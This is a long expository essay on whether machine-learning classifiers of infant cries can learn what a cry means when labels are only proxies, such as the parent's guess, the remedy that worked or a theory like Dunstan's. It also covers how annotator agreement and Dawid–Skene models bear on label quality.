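# Can a model learn what a signal means when no ground truth exists? The case of infant cries

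## Why infant cries test learning without ground truth

Infant cry classification is the attempt to tell from a recording why a baby is crying. Researchers train models to do this, and companies sell some of these models to parents as phone apps. The training data come from everyday scenes in which, for example, a baby cries, a parent feeds it, the crying stops, and someone labels the recording "hungry." The model's builders then treat "hungry" as the correct answer, although the baby can't confirm it.

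*Infant cries convey both stable and dynamic information about age and identity* (Lockhart-Bouron, Anikin and colleagues, 2023) describes a careful version of this procedure. The researchers recorded 24 babies at home near Saint-Étienne, France, for 48 hours at a time over the first few months of life. For every bout of crying, the parents wrote down what they thought the cause was, what they tried, and what finally worked. In 75% of cases, the supposed cause matched the action that stopped the crying. Where the two disagreed, the researchers inferred the cause from the action, which they considered more reliable and objective.

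Labeling a cry by what stops it is sensible, but the remedy doesn't always reveal the cause. Breastfeeding also calms babies who are crying about something other than hunger. *Translating evidence*, a review of pain treatment during needle procedures, pooled five studies and found that newborns cried about 41 seconds less if their mothers breastfed them than if they got no treatment. *Pain Management During Neonatal Blood Sampling*, an overview of reviews from September 2026, concludes that breastfeeding probably lowers scores on a standard newborn pain scale by a large amount. The needle caused those cries, but someone who saw only the crying and the feed would have labeled them "hungry".

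A baby's hunger is a latent state, which means that people cannot observe it directly and have to infer it from signs. The word beside the recording is a proxy label, which stands in for that state. Ground truth usually means the values that builders treat as correct when they train and score a model, whether or not they are. Researchers in remote sensing, the study of the Earth from aircraft and satellites, have used the term since the 1960s. *Position* (Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff, 2026) quotes one definition of it as "information obtained by direct measurement at ground level". Someone can visit the site of a dark patch on a satellite image to see whether it is forest, but nobody can check a baby's hunger directly.

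### How a cry classifier works

Most cry classifiers are trained by supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that come with answers. Each example is a clip of crying, and its answer is a label from a short list, such as hungry, tired or in pain. *A review of infant cry analysis and classification* (Ji, Mudiyanselage and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual steps. Researchers record and label the cries, remove noise and silence, and turn each clip into numbers called features. One feature is pitch, which is roughly 250 to 700 hertz for a crying baby and 85 to 200 hertz for an adult's voice.

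A classifier is a mathematical rule that takes in those numbers and returns a label. Training adjusts the rule's settings so that its outputs match the labels as often as possible on one part of the data, the training set. The researchers then run the classifier on a test set of clips they kept aside, because a classifier could label its training set perfectly by memorising it and then fail on every new cry.

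The simplest score is accuracy, the share of test clips on which the classifier's output matches the label. Accuracy should be compared with the chance level, the score expected from random guessing, which is 33.3% with three equally likely classes and 20% with five. Even this comparison can mislead when one class dominates. Ji and colleagues report that Donate a Cry, a public collection of 457 clips, has 382 labeled hungry, 27 discomfort, 24 tired, 16 belly pain and 8 burping. A program that ignored the sound and always output "hungry" would be 83.6% accurate on this collection.

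Macro-F1 gives a low score to a program that has learned nothing and always answers "hungry". It is based on the precision *P* and recall *R* for each class. For "hungry", *P* is the share of the clips the program called hungry that carry that label, and *R* is the share of the clips carrying that label that the program called hungry. The F1 score for a class is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). The program has *P* = 0.836 and *R* = 1 for "hungry", so its F1 for that class is 0.91. Its F1 for each of the other four classes is 0 because it never identifies any of their clips. Macro-F1 is the unweighted average over the five classes, about 0.18.

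All of these scores compare the classifier's output with the label, not with the baby's actual state. A classifier that reproduced every Saint-Étienne label based on the action that worked would have an accuracy of 100%, but the same outputs would be only about 75% accurate if scored against what the parents believed. The recordings don't show which set of labels is closer to the truth.

### What "no ground truth" can mean

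People say "there is no ground truth" about several different problems, and what helps with one may be useless for another. Infant cries may therefore not be an ordinary case, even if, as Högberg and colleagues argue, people construct every ground truth through their choices of instruments, experts and categories.

Sometimes ground truth exists but is expensive to obtain. Some researchers train classifiers to detect deafness from a baby's cry, and Baby Chillanto, a widely used Mexican collection, has 879 one-second segments from deaf infants. A hearing test can establish whether a particular baby is deaf, and all 24 babies in the Saint-Étienne study had passed a hearing screen. If a deafness classifier has doubtful labels, researchers can pay for more tests. When nobody pays, people tend to label by convention instead. Högberg and colleagues give the example of a popular mushroom dataset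 whose source grouped species of "unknown edibility" with the poisonous ones. The dataset doesn't record which species these were, so later users have treated a cautious guess as fact.

Hunger is a harder case because people can only infer it from indirect evidence, such as the time since the last meal, eager sucking, or the opinion of a parent who knows the baby well. Each of these can be wrong, and people can only check one against another. Spending more money would help less here than it does for deafness. A million more recordings labeled by what stopped the crying could train a very good model of what stops crying, but we still wouldn't know how often that matches what started it.

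The categories themselves may also match no real division. Högberg and colleagues describe a project that trained a model to sort the surface of Mars into 14 terrain types, with 74% accuracy. When the investigators merged these into 5 coarser types and trained again, accuracy rose to 92%. Neither list is the true one, and which is better depends on what a mission planner needs to distinguish. Lists of infant needs seem to involve similar choices. To fit four cry collections into one scheme of five classes, *How Far Do Foundation Models Transfer to Infant Signals?* (Wu, 2026) puts "burping" under "need-soothing", treating it as a request for a caregiver to do something. Other collections keep burping as a separate class. A baby can also be hungry and tired at once, and then any single label the parent picks is wrong. If the graded signal hypothesis is right, cries express how distressed a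 baby is rather than which need caused the distress, so even a correct list of needs would be unsuitable for sorting cries.

Detecting crying in household audio is very hard, even though it has none of these problems. *Automated Analysis of Naturalistic Recordings in Early Childhood* (2025) cites work in which models trained on laboratory recordings fell from an F1 of 65.6% in the laboratory to 23.6% on real-world recordings. The researchers could measure this drop because a person can listen to the audio and hear whether a baby is crying. A model that names the cause of the crying could fail just as badly in people's homes, and listening to the recordings would not reveal the failure.

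### What a cry could mean

Even to keep a perfect record, we would have to decide what to record, because "this cry means hunger" can mean at least three things. It can refer to the event that set off the crying, such as a missed feed, to the baby's internal state, or to what the cry leads a listener to do, which is to come and feed the baby.

People who study animal communication have argued about this for decades. Vervet monkeys, for example, give acoustically different alarm calls for different predators. According to *Conspecific alarm calls, but not food-associated calls*, researchers count a call as "functionally referential" if animals reliably produce it for a specific thing and hearers respond as they would to the thing itself. An observer can see both of these, and neither requires knowing what the caller feels. This is practical because, according to *Bonobos Extract Meaning from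 Call Sequences*, internal states have proved very hard to measure, and researchers have often made more progress by relating external events to receivers' responses.

Some definitions of a signal focus on the receiver. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Communication* quotes the biologists Maynard Smith and Harper, who define a signal as an act or structure that alters the behaviour of other organisms, evolved because of that effect, and works because the receiver's response also evolved. Crying fits this definition because it brings an adult. A cry could do this without specifying any need, as long as the adult then tries things until one works.

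This matters for labels, because care can succeed when a cry is uninformative and fail when it is informative. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* describes a simple model in which a sender has a rule that turns states into signals and a receiver has a rule that turns signals into acts. A signal carries information about a state if the two are statistically correlated, even if the receiver picks the worst possible act every time. A hunger cry would therefore be just as informative if parents always answered it with a clean diaper. In a more realistic case, a parent tries feeding, changing and cuddling, and usually ends the crying eventually, even if the sound indicated only that the baby was upset. If feeding worked, the cry goes into the dataset as "hungry".

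Nearly all cry classifiers are presented as identifying the event or internal state behind a cry. The App Store listing for *Cry Analyzer*, on sale in 2026, says the app can tell parents whether a baby is hungry, tired, gassy or fussy. A Taiwanese app covered by Reuters' *App Differentiates a Baby's Crying Sounds* (2016) used the classes hunger, wet diaper, sleepiness and pain, of which a parent can check only the wet diaper by looking. Labels taken from the action that worked record what a listener did. Wu is unusually frank about the difference between a label and the baby's actual state, and defines the target as the need that the caregiver wrote down, "an annotation convention, not a physiological ground truth".

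### From trained nurses to deep learning

The belief that cries come in distinct types is older than the computer models. Its best-known source is a series of studies that began with *The identification of some specific meanings in infant vocalization* (Wasz-Höckert, Partanen and colleagues, 1964). The group studied birth, pain, hunger and pleasure cries. *Perceptual Dimensions of Infants' Cry Signals* (Brennan, 1979), which reused 24 of their recordings, describes how they were made. The group recorded birth cries within five minutes of the head appearing and pain cries after an injection or a pinch. Pleasure cries came from babies who had just been fed and changed and were lying comfortably. Hunger cries came about four hours after the previous meal, and the researchers kept a recording only if the baby then accepted a feed. Anyone present could witness a birth or a pinch, but the researchers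 had to infer hunger from these two proxies.

Adult listeners in these studies could reliably tell the four types apart. But in *Perceptual responses to infant crying* (Müller, Hollien and Murry, 1974), eighteen mothers heard cries from three situations and generally could not match the cries to the situations. They did no better with their own babies' cries.

The idea that infant cries contain a code persisted, and in 2006 Priscilla Dunstan, an Australian former opera singer, released a DVD course teaching parents to recognize five sounds, including "neh" for hungry and "owh" for sleepy. Lockhart-Bouron and colleagues note that the five categories had not been scientifically validated. Engineers nevertheless extracted the cries from the DVD and trained classifiers on them, using Dunstan's translations as labels.

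By then neural networks, models made of many simple connected units, were already common in cry research. Phone apps followed in the 2010s. The developers of the Taiwanese app reported accuracy of up to 92% for babies under two weeks old. One of them told the press that this figure was based on "feedback from users", who were parents who had already seen the app's answer. Deep learning, which uses larger networks that can learn their own features from the sound, became the main approach from about 2019. *Advances in Infant Cry Paralinguistic Classification* (Owino and Shibwabo, 2025) reviewed 126 studies and found that close to nine in ten had produced nothing in practical use. The newest work starts from large models already trained on speech or general audio. *ChildVox* (2026), a set of tests for such models, includes a prompt in which the model must choose hunger, loneliness or discomfort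 as the most likely cause of a cry.

Reviews repeatedly cite a study by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues in which people who had trained on a set of cries reached at best 33.09% accuracy, while an algorithm reached 80.56% on the same data. Ji and colleagues and Wang, Cai and colleagues, in *The significance of an infant's cry* (2025), take this as a sign that machines are easier to train for the job than people. They may be right, but the algorithm might also have picked up something in the recordings that goes along with the labels and has little to do with why the babies were crying. The two percentages would look the same either way. *Speech transformer models for extracting information from baby cries* (2025) used some of the newer speech models, and its researchers "remain unconvinced, at this stage," that their approach can identify a cry's cause. If nobody can look up why a baby cried,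 what evidence could show whether a classifier that reproduces its labels has learned something about the baby or only about how the labels and recordings were made?

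## Where the labels come from

How people made the labels partly determines whether a classifier has learned about babies or only about the labels. A label's provenance is the record of who or what produced it, from which information and by which rule. Most cry collections include little of this. *Infant Cry Analysis*, by Hashemi, Kolivand and colleagues, tabulates 15 datasets by creator, classes, age, ethnic diversity, recording environment and limitations, but has no column for who chose the labels or how. Provenance matters because labels rest on very unequal evidence. For example, one "pain" label means that somebody saw a needle go in, while one "hungry" label means only that the cry sounded like "neh."

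### A known event

The most reliable labels come from events that anyone in the room can see. In *Defining and distinguishing infant behavioral states using acoustic cry analysis*, Parga, Lewin and colleagues (2019) trained a phone app called ChatterBaby partly on 353 cries from vaccinations and ear piercings. The babies cried when a needle went in, so labeling these as pain cries requires only a small inference.

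The pain label is still an inference. Parga and colleagues point out that pain is subjective and that they could not assess how much of it the babies felt. A baby may also be crying because a stranger has just undressed it and held it still. The Indian Infant Cry Sounds Database (ICSD) has separate classes for pain and discomfort, but *A Database of Infant Cry Sounds* (Sharma, Asthana and Mittal, 2015) gives vaccination as an example of both.

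Researchers can also apply a good label too broadly. Parga and colleagues ran their classifier on cries from 64 babies whose parents reported colic, prolonged crying that doctors usually can't explain. On average it gave these cries a 73% probability of pain, compared with 67% for the needle cries. The researchers suggested that colic may be painful and that doctors might consider pain relief. But the "pain" class contained only needle cries, so a high score means that a cry resembles those more than the fussy and hungry ones. Loudness, energy and pitch all tended to rise in the order fussy, hungry, pain, colic. A classifier that had learned only how intense a cry is would probably have given much the same result.

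Few other needs begin with a visible event. For hunger, the closest substitute is the time since the last meal. The 1960s recordings were made about four hours after a meal, but a baby can cry at that hour for some other reason.

### The caregiver's belief

Most public labels are somebody's opinion at the time. According to the documentation for Donate-a-Cry's *donateacry-corpus*, parents recorded their babies with a phone app and tagged each clip with the "suspected reason", choosing among hungry, needs burping, belly pain, discomfort, tired, lonely, cold or hot, scared, and don't know. The project published the uploads "unchecked".

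The parent's label may well be right. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, suggests that parents' labels often are, because parents know how long ago the baby was fed or changed. But the recording doesn't contain that information. If two cries sound the same and the parents call one "hungry" because the baby last ate three hours ago, a model that gets only the sound can't learn the difference.

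The version of Donate-a-Cry that researchers commonly use has 457 clips in five classes, and none is tagged "don't know". Either no contributor chose that tag, or somebody removed or relabeled the clips that had it. The lonely, scared, and cold-or-hot tags have also disappeared, which makes the second explanation seem much more likely to me.

In the ICSD, two doctors and the parents named the cause of each cry together. Sharma and colleagues recorded 33 infants in a doctor's room in Hyderabad and asked the parents not to comfort the baby for a short while, so that the recording would be clean. As a result, nobody could yet see what would have calmed the baby. The paper calls the labels "ground truth" and the "actual cause", but its conclusion describes them as inferences by doctors and parents. It does better than most in giving cries with two or more causes a category of their own, as it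 does for cries set off by hearing another baby cry.

### What stopped the crying

Feeding also calms babies who aren't hungry, so labels based on what stopped the crying can be wrong. An example with invented numbers shows how serious this problem can be.

Suppose 40% of crying babies are hungry. Feeding stops 90% of the hungry cries and 60% of the others, and parents always try feeding first. Out of 100 episodes, feeding ends 36 of the 40 that come from hungry babies and 36 of the other 60. The parents therefore write "hunger" 72 times, and half of those labels are wrong.

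In general, let *h* be the share of crying babies who are hungry, *a* the share of hungry cries that feeding stops, and *b* the share of other cries that it stops. Then

share of episodes labeled "hunger" = *ha* + (1 − *h*)*b*

share of those labels that are wrong = (1 − *h*)*b* / [*ha* + (1 − *h*)*b*]

The labels carry some information, mostly when feeding fails. Only 4 of the 28 babies in that group are hungry, so a failed feeding lowers the probability of hunger from 40% to about 14%. A successful feeding raises it only to 50%.

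The labels also depend on the parents' habits. Suppose the same parents start by cuddling instead, and cuddling ends 60% of cries whatever the cause. They now try feeding in only 40 of the 100 episodes, and it ends about 29 of them. "Hunger" labels drop from 72 to about 29, although the babies and their cries haven't changed.

Nobody could discover the problem from the records alone. If 72% of the babies had been hungry, and feeding had stopped every hungry cry and no others, the parents would also have written "hunger" 72 times, and every label would have been right. Telling these two situations apart requires knowing how often feeding calms a baby who is crying for another reason. Trials of breastfeeding during needle procedures give some idea of this for pain, because the experimenters know what started the crying. An equivalent experiment for tiredness or loneliness is hard to imagine.

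### What an expert heard

Lichuan Liu, an electrical engineer at Northern Illinois University, built a cry classifier on expert knowledge because, she says in Smithsonian Magazine's *A Translator for Baby Cries?*, experienced nurses and pediatricians can tell why a baby is crying, and they told her that the sound contains clues. But a nurse at the bedside can also see the baby and the clock. An expert who labels a recording afterwards may have only the sound, in which case the label can't add information about the baby beyond what is in the recording.

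For ChatterBaby's hungry and fussy labels, a caregiver named the baby's state, and then two of the researchers, both mothers of more than one child, listened to the clip and judged it too. The team threw out the 11.8% of cries on which the three did not all agree. This probably removed some mistakes, but it would also have removed any cry from a truly hungry baby that happened to sound fussy. The remaining cries sound the way experienced listeners expect, while an app used at home also has to classify cries that don't. Even on this selected set, the classifier was right for only 71.5% of cries across the three classes.

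The reasoning is more circular in *Multi-modal analysis of infant cry types characterization* (2023), a study of 38 healthy newborns at a Barcelona hospital. Laguna, Pusil and colleagues recorded the babies' cries together with their brain activity, blood oxygen, faces and movements. They cut 156 episodes of crying into 5,002 short units and sorted them into hungry, sleepy, fussy, burp and distress. Their classifier, AMSI, reached 92% accuracy.

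The researchers labeled the cries partly by when the baby had fed and partly by how the cry sounded. A hungry cry had to come before a feed and consist of short, rhythmic sounds with a pitch of 200 to 600 hertz. A sleepy cry had to come after a feed and be softer and longer, with a falling melody. Two of the researchers applied these criteria while looking at pictures of the sound, and the team excluded any cry on which its experts disagreed. The paper then reports that hungry cries are shorter than the other kinds and that sleepy cries have a falling melody, but these results largely follow from the criteria. The criteria also account for some of the 92%, since a program that analyzes sound can learn a rule about sound without detecting hunger.

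It is fine to define crying by its sound, as annotators for HomeBank, a repository of home audio recordings, do when they describe it as "loud, rhythmic, harsh and sudden". But a cry study can't define hunger that way, because it still needs to show that hunger has a distinctive sound.

The body measurements avoid some of this circularity. When Laguna and colleagues gave simpler classifiers only the brain, oxygen and behavior data, they were 61% accurate, compared with 74% for the sound features alone. With five classes, 61% is well above chance, which suggests that the categories correspond to some real difference between the babies. But that difference might be whether they had just eaten, which was part of the definition. The higher accuracy with sound doesn't show that sound carries more information about the cause, because the labelers had used the sound.

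Both people who did the main labeling worked for Zoundream, which, according to Euronews' *Zoundream* (2023), has created an app to suggest what a baby wants. People from one company therefore chose the criteria, applied them and tested their own program on the results, though this doesn't make the labels wrong.

### A theory of what sounds mean

Priscilla Dunstan's system labels a cry from its sound alone. If a listener decides that the sound is "neh", the cry is labeled "hungry", because the theory assigns that meaning to the sound. This is a very easy way to label cries if the theory is right, but if it is wrong, the labels can be completely consistent and still give no information about hunger.

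Tawfik (2026), in *InfantCry-DBL*, extends the method to recordings unrelated to Dunstan's videos. He trained annotators with written instructions and 337 clips cut from the videos. They then labeled other recordings by ear, including clips from CryCeleb, a large collection of infant cries. He dropped any clip that two annotators labeled differently. He reports that this removed 33.7% of 1,842 candidates from CryCeleb and left 620. But 620 is 33.7% of 1,842, so he seems to have dropped about two-thirds of them. That is a lot for supposedly universal sounds, though some clips may have been dropped for other reasons.

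A Romanian group tried to test the Dunstan theory in *Dunstan Baby Language Classification with CNN* (Bratan, Gheorghe and colleagues, 2021). They trained a neural network on recordings of Australian babies and ran it on recordings of Romanian babies, which doctors and two Dunstan experts had labeled separately. They compared the network's output with the Dunstan experts' labels and concluded that they had "proved that Dunstan language is universal".

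The comparison can't show that the sounds mean what Dunstan says they mean, because the network and the experts had both learned her categories. Their agreement shows that both can recognize her five sounds in another country, but it would be just as high if "neh" had no connection with hunger. Testing the meaning would require evidence about hunger that didn't depend on the sound, such as a record of which babies went on to feed eagerly.

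### Two apps and their evidence

App makers can also get labels from what happens after the app gives its answer. Two products have relied on these labels for their headline accuracy figures.

The older product, Biloop Technologic's Cry Translator, sorted cries into hungry, sleepy, annoyed, stressed and bored. Clay Jones, a pediatrician who writes for Science-Based Medicine, describes its clinical trial from a machine translation of the Spanish report. His account is scornful, but the design he describes is simple enough to judge. A pediatrician who had helped develop the product used it on 104 infants over about two years. He followed the advice that came with each answer and counted the answer as correct if the baby calmed down, which happened 96% of the time.

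The doctor knew what the device had answered, he had a stake in the result, and according to Jones the report never defined what counted as calm. The trial would still have failed with a neutral observer and a stopwatch, because the remedies overlap. The advice for both "nerves" and "bored" included gentle rocking, and the advice for both "sleep" and "bored" included talking softly. Nearly all the advice involved handling the baby.

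Each answer came with two to four things to try. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each one calms 60% of crying babies regardless of the cause, independently of the others. After two attempts 84% of the babies are calm, after three 94%, and after four 97%. A device that picked its answers at random could therefore have scored about as well as Cry Translator did. The obvious control was to give some of the babies the advice for a randomly chosen cause, but Jones doesn't mention one.

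The promotional claim was closer to the evidence than the accuracy claim. iClarified, a technology news site, repeated the claim that the app's tips were "proven 96% effective". That claim is about soothing the baby, which may be almost all a parent cares about, and doesn't address why the baby was crying.

Parents judged whether the Taiwanese Infant Cries Translator was right, and their feedback produced its accuracy figure of 92% for babies under two weeks. They could revise an answer if they thought the situation contradicted it. The developers collected about 200,000 crying sounds from about 100 newborns over two years. One of them, Chang Chuan-yu, told Fox News that accuracy was 84 or 85% at one or two months and 77% at four months.

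In the household from the feeding example, an app that always answered "hungry" would do well by this standard. The parents would feed the baby, the crying would stop 72% of the time, and they would presumably confirm the answer when it did, but the app would be right only 40% of the time. Parents' corrections also help adjust the app to their own baby, so a mistaken confirmation could make it more likely to answer "hungry" next time.

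The decline with age is also inconclusive, because two explanations predict it. The developers attribute it to the growing influence of the baby's environment. Jones thinks younger babies are easier to calm, so almost any answer appears to work for them.

The developers had a better source of labels available. Chen Si-da, the pediatrician on the team, told Fox News that a hungry newborn wriggles its mouth, licks its lips, and turns its head to look for the breast. These signs wouldn't have proved hunger, but an observer could have recorded them without seeing the app's answer, so they would have been a separate source of evidence.

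### The main collections

The most widely used collections mix these sources, sometimes within one list of classes. The counts for Baby Chillanto, the Dunstan videos and the set by Chang and Tsai come from Hashemi and colleagues.

| Collection | Size | Classes | What the labels rest on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baby Chillanto | 2,268 segments | 879 deaf, 507 normal, 350 hunger, 340 asphyxia, 192 pain | Diagnoses for deafness and asphyxia; clinical recordings throughout |
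| Dunstan videos | 315 clips | 106 sleepy, 61 discomfort, 56 hungry, 55 burping, 37 belly pain | Dunstan's theory |
| Donate-a-Cry | 457 clips | 382 hungry, 75 in four other classes | The contributor's suspicion |
| ChatterBaby | 1,071 cries | 380 colic, 353 pain, 171 fussy, 167 hungry | Parents for colic; a needle for pain; caregiver and two listeners for the rest |
| ICSD | 76 recordings | Six causes, including pain, hunger and ailment | Doctors and parents in the room |
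| Baby2020, ages 0–3 months | 2,190 recordings | 1,000 sleepy, 600 awake, 590 hungry | Parents' long recordings, which researchers later cut into labeled events |
| Laguna and colleagues | 5,002 cry units | Hungry, sleepy, fussy, burp, distress | Timing of feeds and the sound itself |
| Chang and Tsai | 19,691 cries | 6,263 hunger, 5,445 pain, 4,927 sleepiness, 3,056 wet diaper | Parents recording at home by phone |

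Baby Chillanto's labels come from sources of very different quality, and a single score for all of them can hide important errors. The collection comes from INAOE, a Mexican research institute whose early cry work had a medical aim. In *Detecting Pathologies from Infant Cry Applying Scaled Conjugate Gradient Neural Networks*, Orozco and Reyes García (2003) set out to separate the cries of deaf babies from normal ones. More than half of the collection's segments carry a diagnosis, and fewer than a quarter carry a cause such as hunger or pain. A program that got every deaf, asphyxia, normal and hunger segment right but called every pain cry "hunger" would be 91.5% accurate on the whole collection, yet useless to a parent wondering whether the baby was hurt.

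Baby2020 includes the label "awake", which isn't a reason to cry. *LMU-Based Sequential Learning and Posterior Ensemble Fusion for Cross-Domain Infant Cry Classification* (2026) also leaves it unclear whether a parent or a researcher decided which stretches of audio to label "hungry". The paper gives the size of a second collection, Baby_Crying, as 371 recordings, but the class counts it lists add up to 665. Some recordings may have yielded several clips, but the paper doesn't make this clear, and anyone who wanted to reproduce the result would need to know.

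### A chain of choices

In a 2026 position paper published at the machine learning conference ICML, Högberg and colleagues argue that all this is normal for data. They argue that every ground truth results from a chain of decisions about where, when and whom to observe, which features to record, who defines the list of labels, and who applies it. A different decision at any point gives a different ground truth for the same task. In one catalog of fresh impact craters on Mars, for instance, scientists counted a crater as fresh only if they had images of the spot from both before and after the impact. Some fresh craters were probably labeled "not fresh" because scientists had no earlier image.

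The labels in Donate-a-Cry come from parents who had installed the app and were willing to record their baby's cries. Many of them chose "hungry", perhaps because babies are often hungry or because hunger is the first explanation that comes to mind.

Donate-a-Cry's clips last 7.72 seconds on average, according to *Infant Cry Detection Using Causal Temporal Representation* (2025). Wu lists their sampling rate as 8,000 measurements a second, so they contain no sound above 4,000 hertz. Such early choices can last for decades. Högberg and colleagues recall that the makers of MNIST, a famous set of handwritten digits, shrank the images to 28 by 28 pixels because of the limits of 1990s computers, and that thousands of classifiers have since worked only at that size. Donate-a-Cry's file names also give the baby's sex and age band, the time, and an ID for the app installation, which doesn't identify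 the baby or the parent. They don't include when the baby was last fed or what the parent did next.

The app's makers then defined the list of reasons and assigned one to each clip. Others divide the causes differently. *ChildVox* has only three, and it groups cold, fever and a full diaper under discomfort, so the label doesn't distinguish a newborn who needs a doctor from one who needs a clean diaper.

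The contributor made the last decision, but the labels kept changing after that. On Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, jstoone posted *donate_a_cry*, a copy "with reduced hunger label". Its 93-byte README is too short to explain how jstoone chose which clips to leave out. Wu found identical recordings with conflicting labels in different collections. For many of them, it is unclear from the released files whether someone judged the cry again or just renamed a folder.

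Högberg and colleagues reject the objection that datasets are simply the best available representation of the facts, because other choices would have produced other "facts". They also reject the idea that an expert works like an oracle or a neutral sensor, because medical experts disagree with one another and even with their own earlier judgments. Finally, they deny that more data would remove the problem, and in the feeding example it wouldn't.

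The argument doesn't provide a way to rank ground truths. People constructed both the needle label and the "neh" label, but the needle label is far better evidence about a baby. Högberg and colleagues come closest to a ranking with "situated reliability", the idea that a dataset can be reliable in one context and not in another. They recommend building several ground truths for the same problem and comparing how a model does on each. This is quite practical for cries, because the Saint-Étienne researchers already had two ground truths for every bout, the parents' belief and the action that worked. If a model did well on only one of them, we would learn something about that label.

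They also want dataset creators to document their choices and the alternatives they passed over. For a cry collection, the failures above suggest what to write down. For each clip, the record should give:

- what happened just before the crying, and when the baby last fed and slept
- who chose the label, whether they saw the baby or only heard the clip, and whether they had already seen an app's answer
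- which labels they could choose from, including "don't know" and more than one cause
- everything the caregiver tried, in order, with how long each attempt lasted and whether the crying stopped
- an ID for the baby, kept separate from the ID of the phone

A dataset of infant cries should include the written rule for assigning labels, how many clips were discarded and why, and every later change to the labels. It should also keep the original opinions along with the final labels, so that others can apply a different rule.

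Parents with a crying baby at night won't fill in all of this. If they add only one extra entry, the most useful is probably a list of what they tried before something worked. The label "tired" is much better supported if the baby refused the breast and then fell asleep after ten minutes of rocking than if the parents went straight to rocking.

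## What disagreement between annotators can and cannot show

Another way to check a label is to ask a second annotator (a person who labels data). If one annotator calls a cry "hungry" and the other calls it "tired", and the baby needed only one thing, at least one of them is wrong. If both say "hungry", they may be right or they may have made the same mistake. So whether a high rate of agreement is a sign of good labels, as researchers often take it to be, depends on why the annotators agree.

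### Measuring agreement

Suppose two adults each label the same 100 cries as "hungry" or "other", with these invented results:

| | B: hungry | B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: hungry | 76 | 8 | 84 |
| A: other | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Total | 84 | 16 | 100 |

They agree on 76 + 8 = 84 cries, so their raw agreement is 84%. But each of them answers "hungry" 84% of the time, and two people who ignored the cries and answered "hungry" at random at that rate would agree about 73% of the time. They would both say "hungry" on 0.84 × 0.84 = 70.6% of the cries and both say "other" on 0.16 × 0.16 = 2.6%.

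Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this. It divides the annotators' improvement over luck by the largest improvement they could have made:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement) = (0.84 − 0.731) / (1 − 0.731) ≈ 0.40

Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. If each adult had said "hungry" for half the cries and they had still agreed on 84 cries, kappa would have been 0.68.

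Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is the observed disagreement and *D*ₑ is the disagreement expected if someone shuffled all the labels among the cries. Here *D*ₒ is 0.16. The two adults gave 200 labels, 168 "hungry" and 32 "other", so two labels drawn at random differ with probability 2 × 168 × 32 / (200 × 199) = 0.27, which is *D*ₑ. Alpha is therefore 0.41, nearly the same as kappa. Its advantage is that it also works with more than two annotators, with missing labels, and with graded scales, where a 6 and a 7 should count as a smaller disagreement than a 2 and a 9.

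Both statistics become hard to interpret when one answer dominates. *Risk Classification Instrument for Orofacial Myofunctional Disorders*, a reliability study of a questionnaire about problems with the muscles of the face and mouth, reports an extreme case. For infants aged 6 to 23 months, two raters agreed 90% of the time on the item about eating meals, but their kappa was 0.000. Kappa is always zero when one rater gives every child the same score, because the observed agreement then equals the agreement expected by chance. AC2, another statistic that corrects for chance, was 0.917 for the same ratings. A single figure can therefore overstate or understate agreement, so it is safer to publish the whole table of ratings.

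The table also gives a minimum error rate. If every cry has exactly one right answer, each of the 16 disputed cries has at least one wrong label, so at least 16 of the 200 labels, or 8%, are wrong. The table gives no useful maximum, because the two adults could be wrong about all 84 cries they agree on.

### Most cries have only one label

Nobody can calculate how much annotators disagree in most public cry collections, because each clip has only one label. *LMU-Based Sequential Learning and Posterior Ensemble Fusion for Cross-Domain Infant Cry Classification* reports class counts for Baby2020 that add up to exactly 2,190, the number of recordings, as they would if each recording had one label. In Donate-a-Cry, each clip's label is the reason one contributor suspected for the cry.

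Where collectors did ask several people, they mostly removed the disagreement. The Indian database's collectors had everyone settle on a cause together, while Laguna's team and Tawfik dropped the disputed clips, which would have shown how hard the task is.

Three people independently annotated every clip in Donate-a-Cry for *Infant Cry Detection Using Causal Temporal Representation*, but they marked only when the crying started and stopped, so each clip still has only one opinion about why the baby was crying. The paper combines the three sets of annotations by majority vote and reports no agreement figure.

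Recordings copied between collections sometimes carry conflicting labels, which look like second opinions. Wu compared the raw files of four collections and found 349 groups of identical recordings with conflicting labels. These groups include 346 of Donate-a-Cry's 457 clips. In 292 of the groups, "hungry" conflicts with another label, most often discomfort (87 groups), cold or hot (86), belly pain (61) or burping (57).

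Wu treats 349 as an upper limit on the number of real second judgments, because some of the conflicts may come only from renamed or repackaged files. If caregivers had produced all these labels by judging the cries afresh, the conflicts would cast serious doubt on the "hungry" labels. But the true number of second judgments could be far lower, so the conflicts are a poor estimate of how often adults disagree, though they are a good reason to distrust merged collections.

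### Estimating accuracy without the answers

With several labels per clip, it also seems possible to work out how accurate each annotator is. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for doing this with medical records in which the patient's true condition is unknown. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a seminal model of how annotators disagree.

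The Dawid–Skene model assumes that every clip has one true class, which nobody sees, and that each class has some overall frequency. Each annotator has an error table with a row for every true class and a column for every label. For example, one parent might call 90% of hungry cries "hungry" and 10% "tired", but 30% of tired cries "hungry" and 70% "tired".

The model also assumes that the annotators' errors are independent given the truth. Among cries from hungry babies, for example, one annotator's mistake must not make another's more or less likely. The probability of a whole set of labels, given the truth, is then the product of one entry from each annotator's table.

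The frequencies and the tables are both unknown at the start. A procedure called expectation–maximization estimates them together:

1. Give each clip provisional probabilities for the classes, usually each class's share of the votes.
2. Treat those probabilities as correct, and use them to estimate how common each class is and to fill in every annotator's error table.
3. Recalculate each clip's probabilities. For each class, multiply its frequency by every annotator's table entry for the label they gave, then scale the results so that they add up to 1.
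4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

This can do better than a majority vote. Suppose there are two equally common classes, "hungry" and "tired", and the tables show one annotator to be 90% accurate and two others 60% accurate. The first annotator labels a cry "hungry" and the other two label it "tired". The product for "hungry" is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 and the product for "tired" is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036, so the model gives "hungry" an 80% probability even though "tired" won the vote.

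The starting point matters because the model would fit the data equally well with the two class names swapped throughout. If we start from the votes, we assume that the annotators are right more often than not. Assuming that their errors are independent causes a deeper problem for cries.

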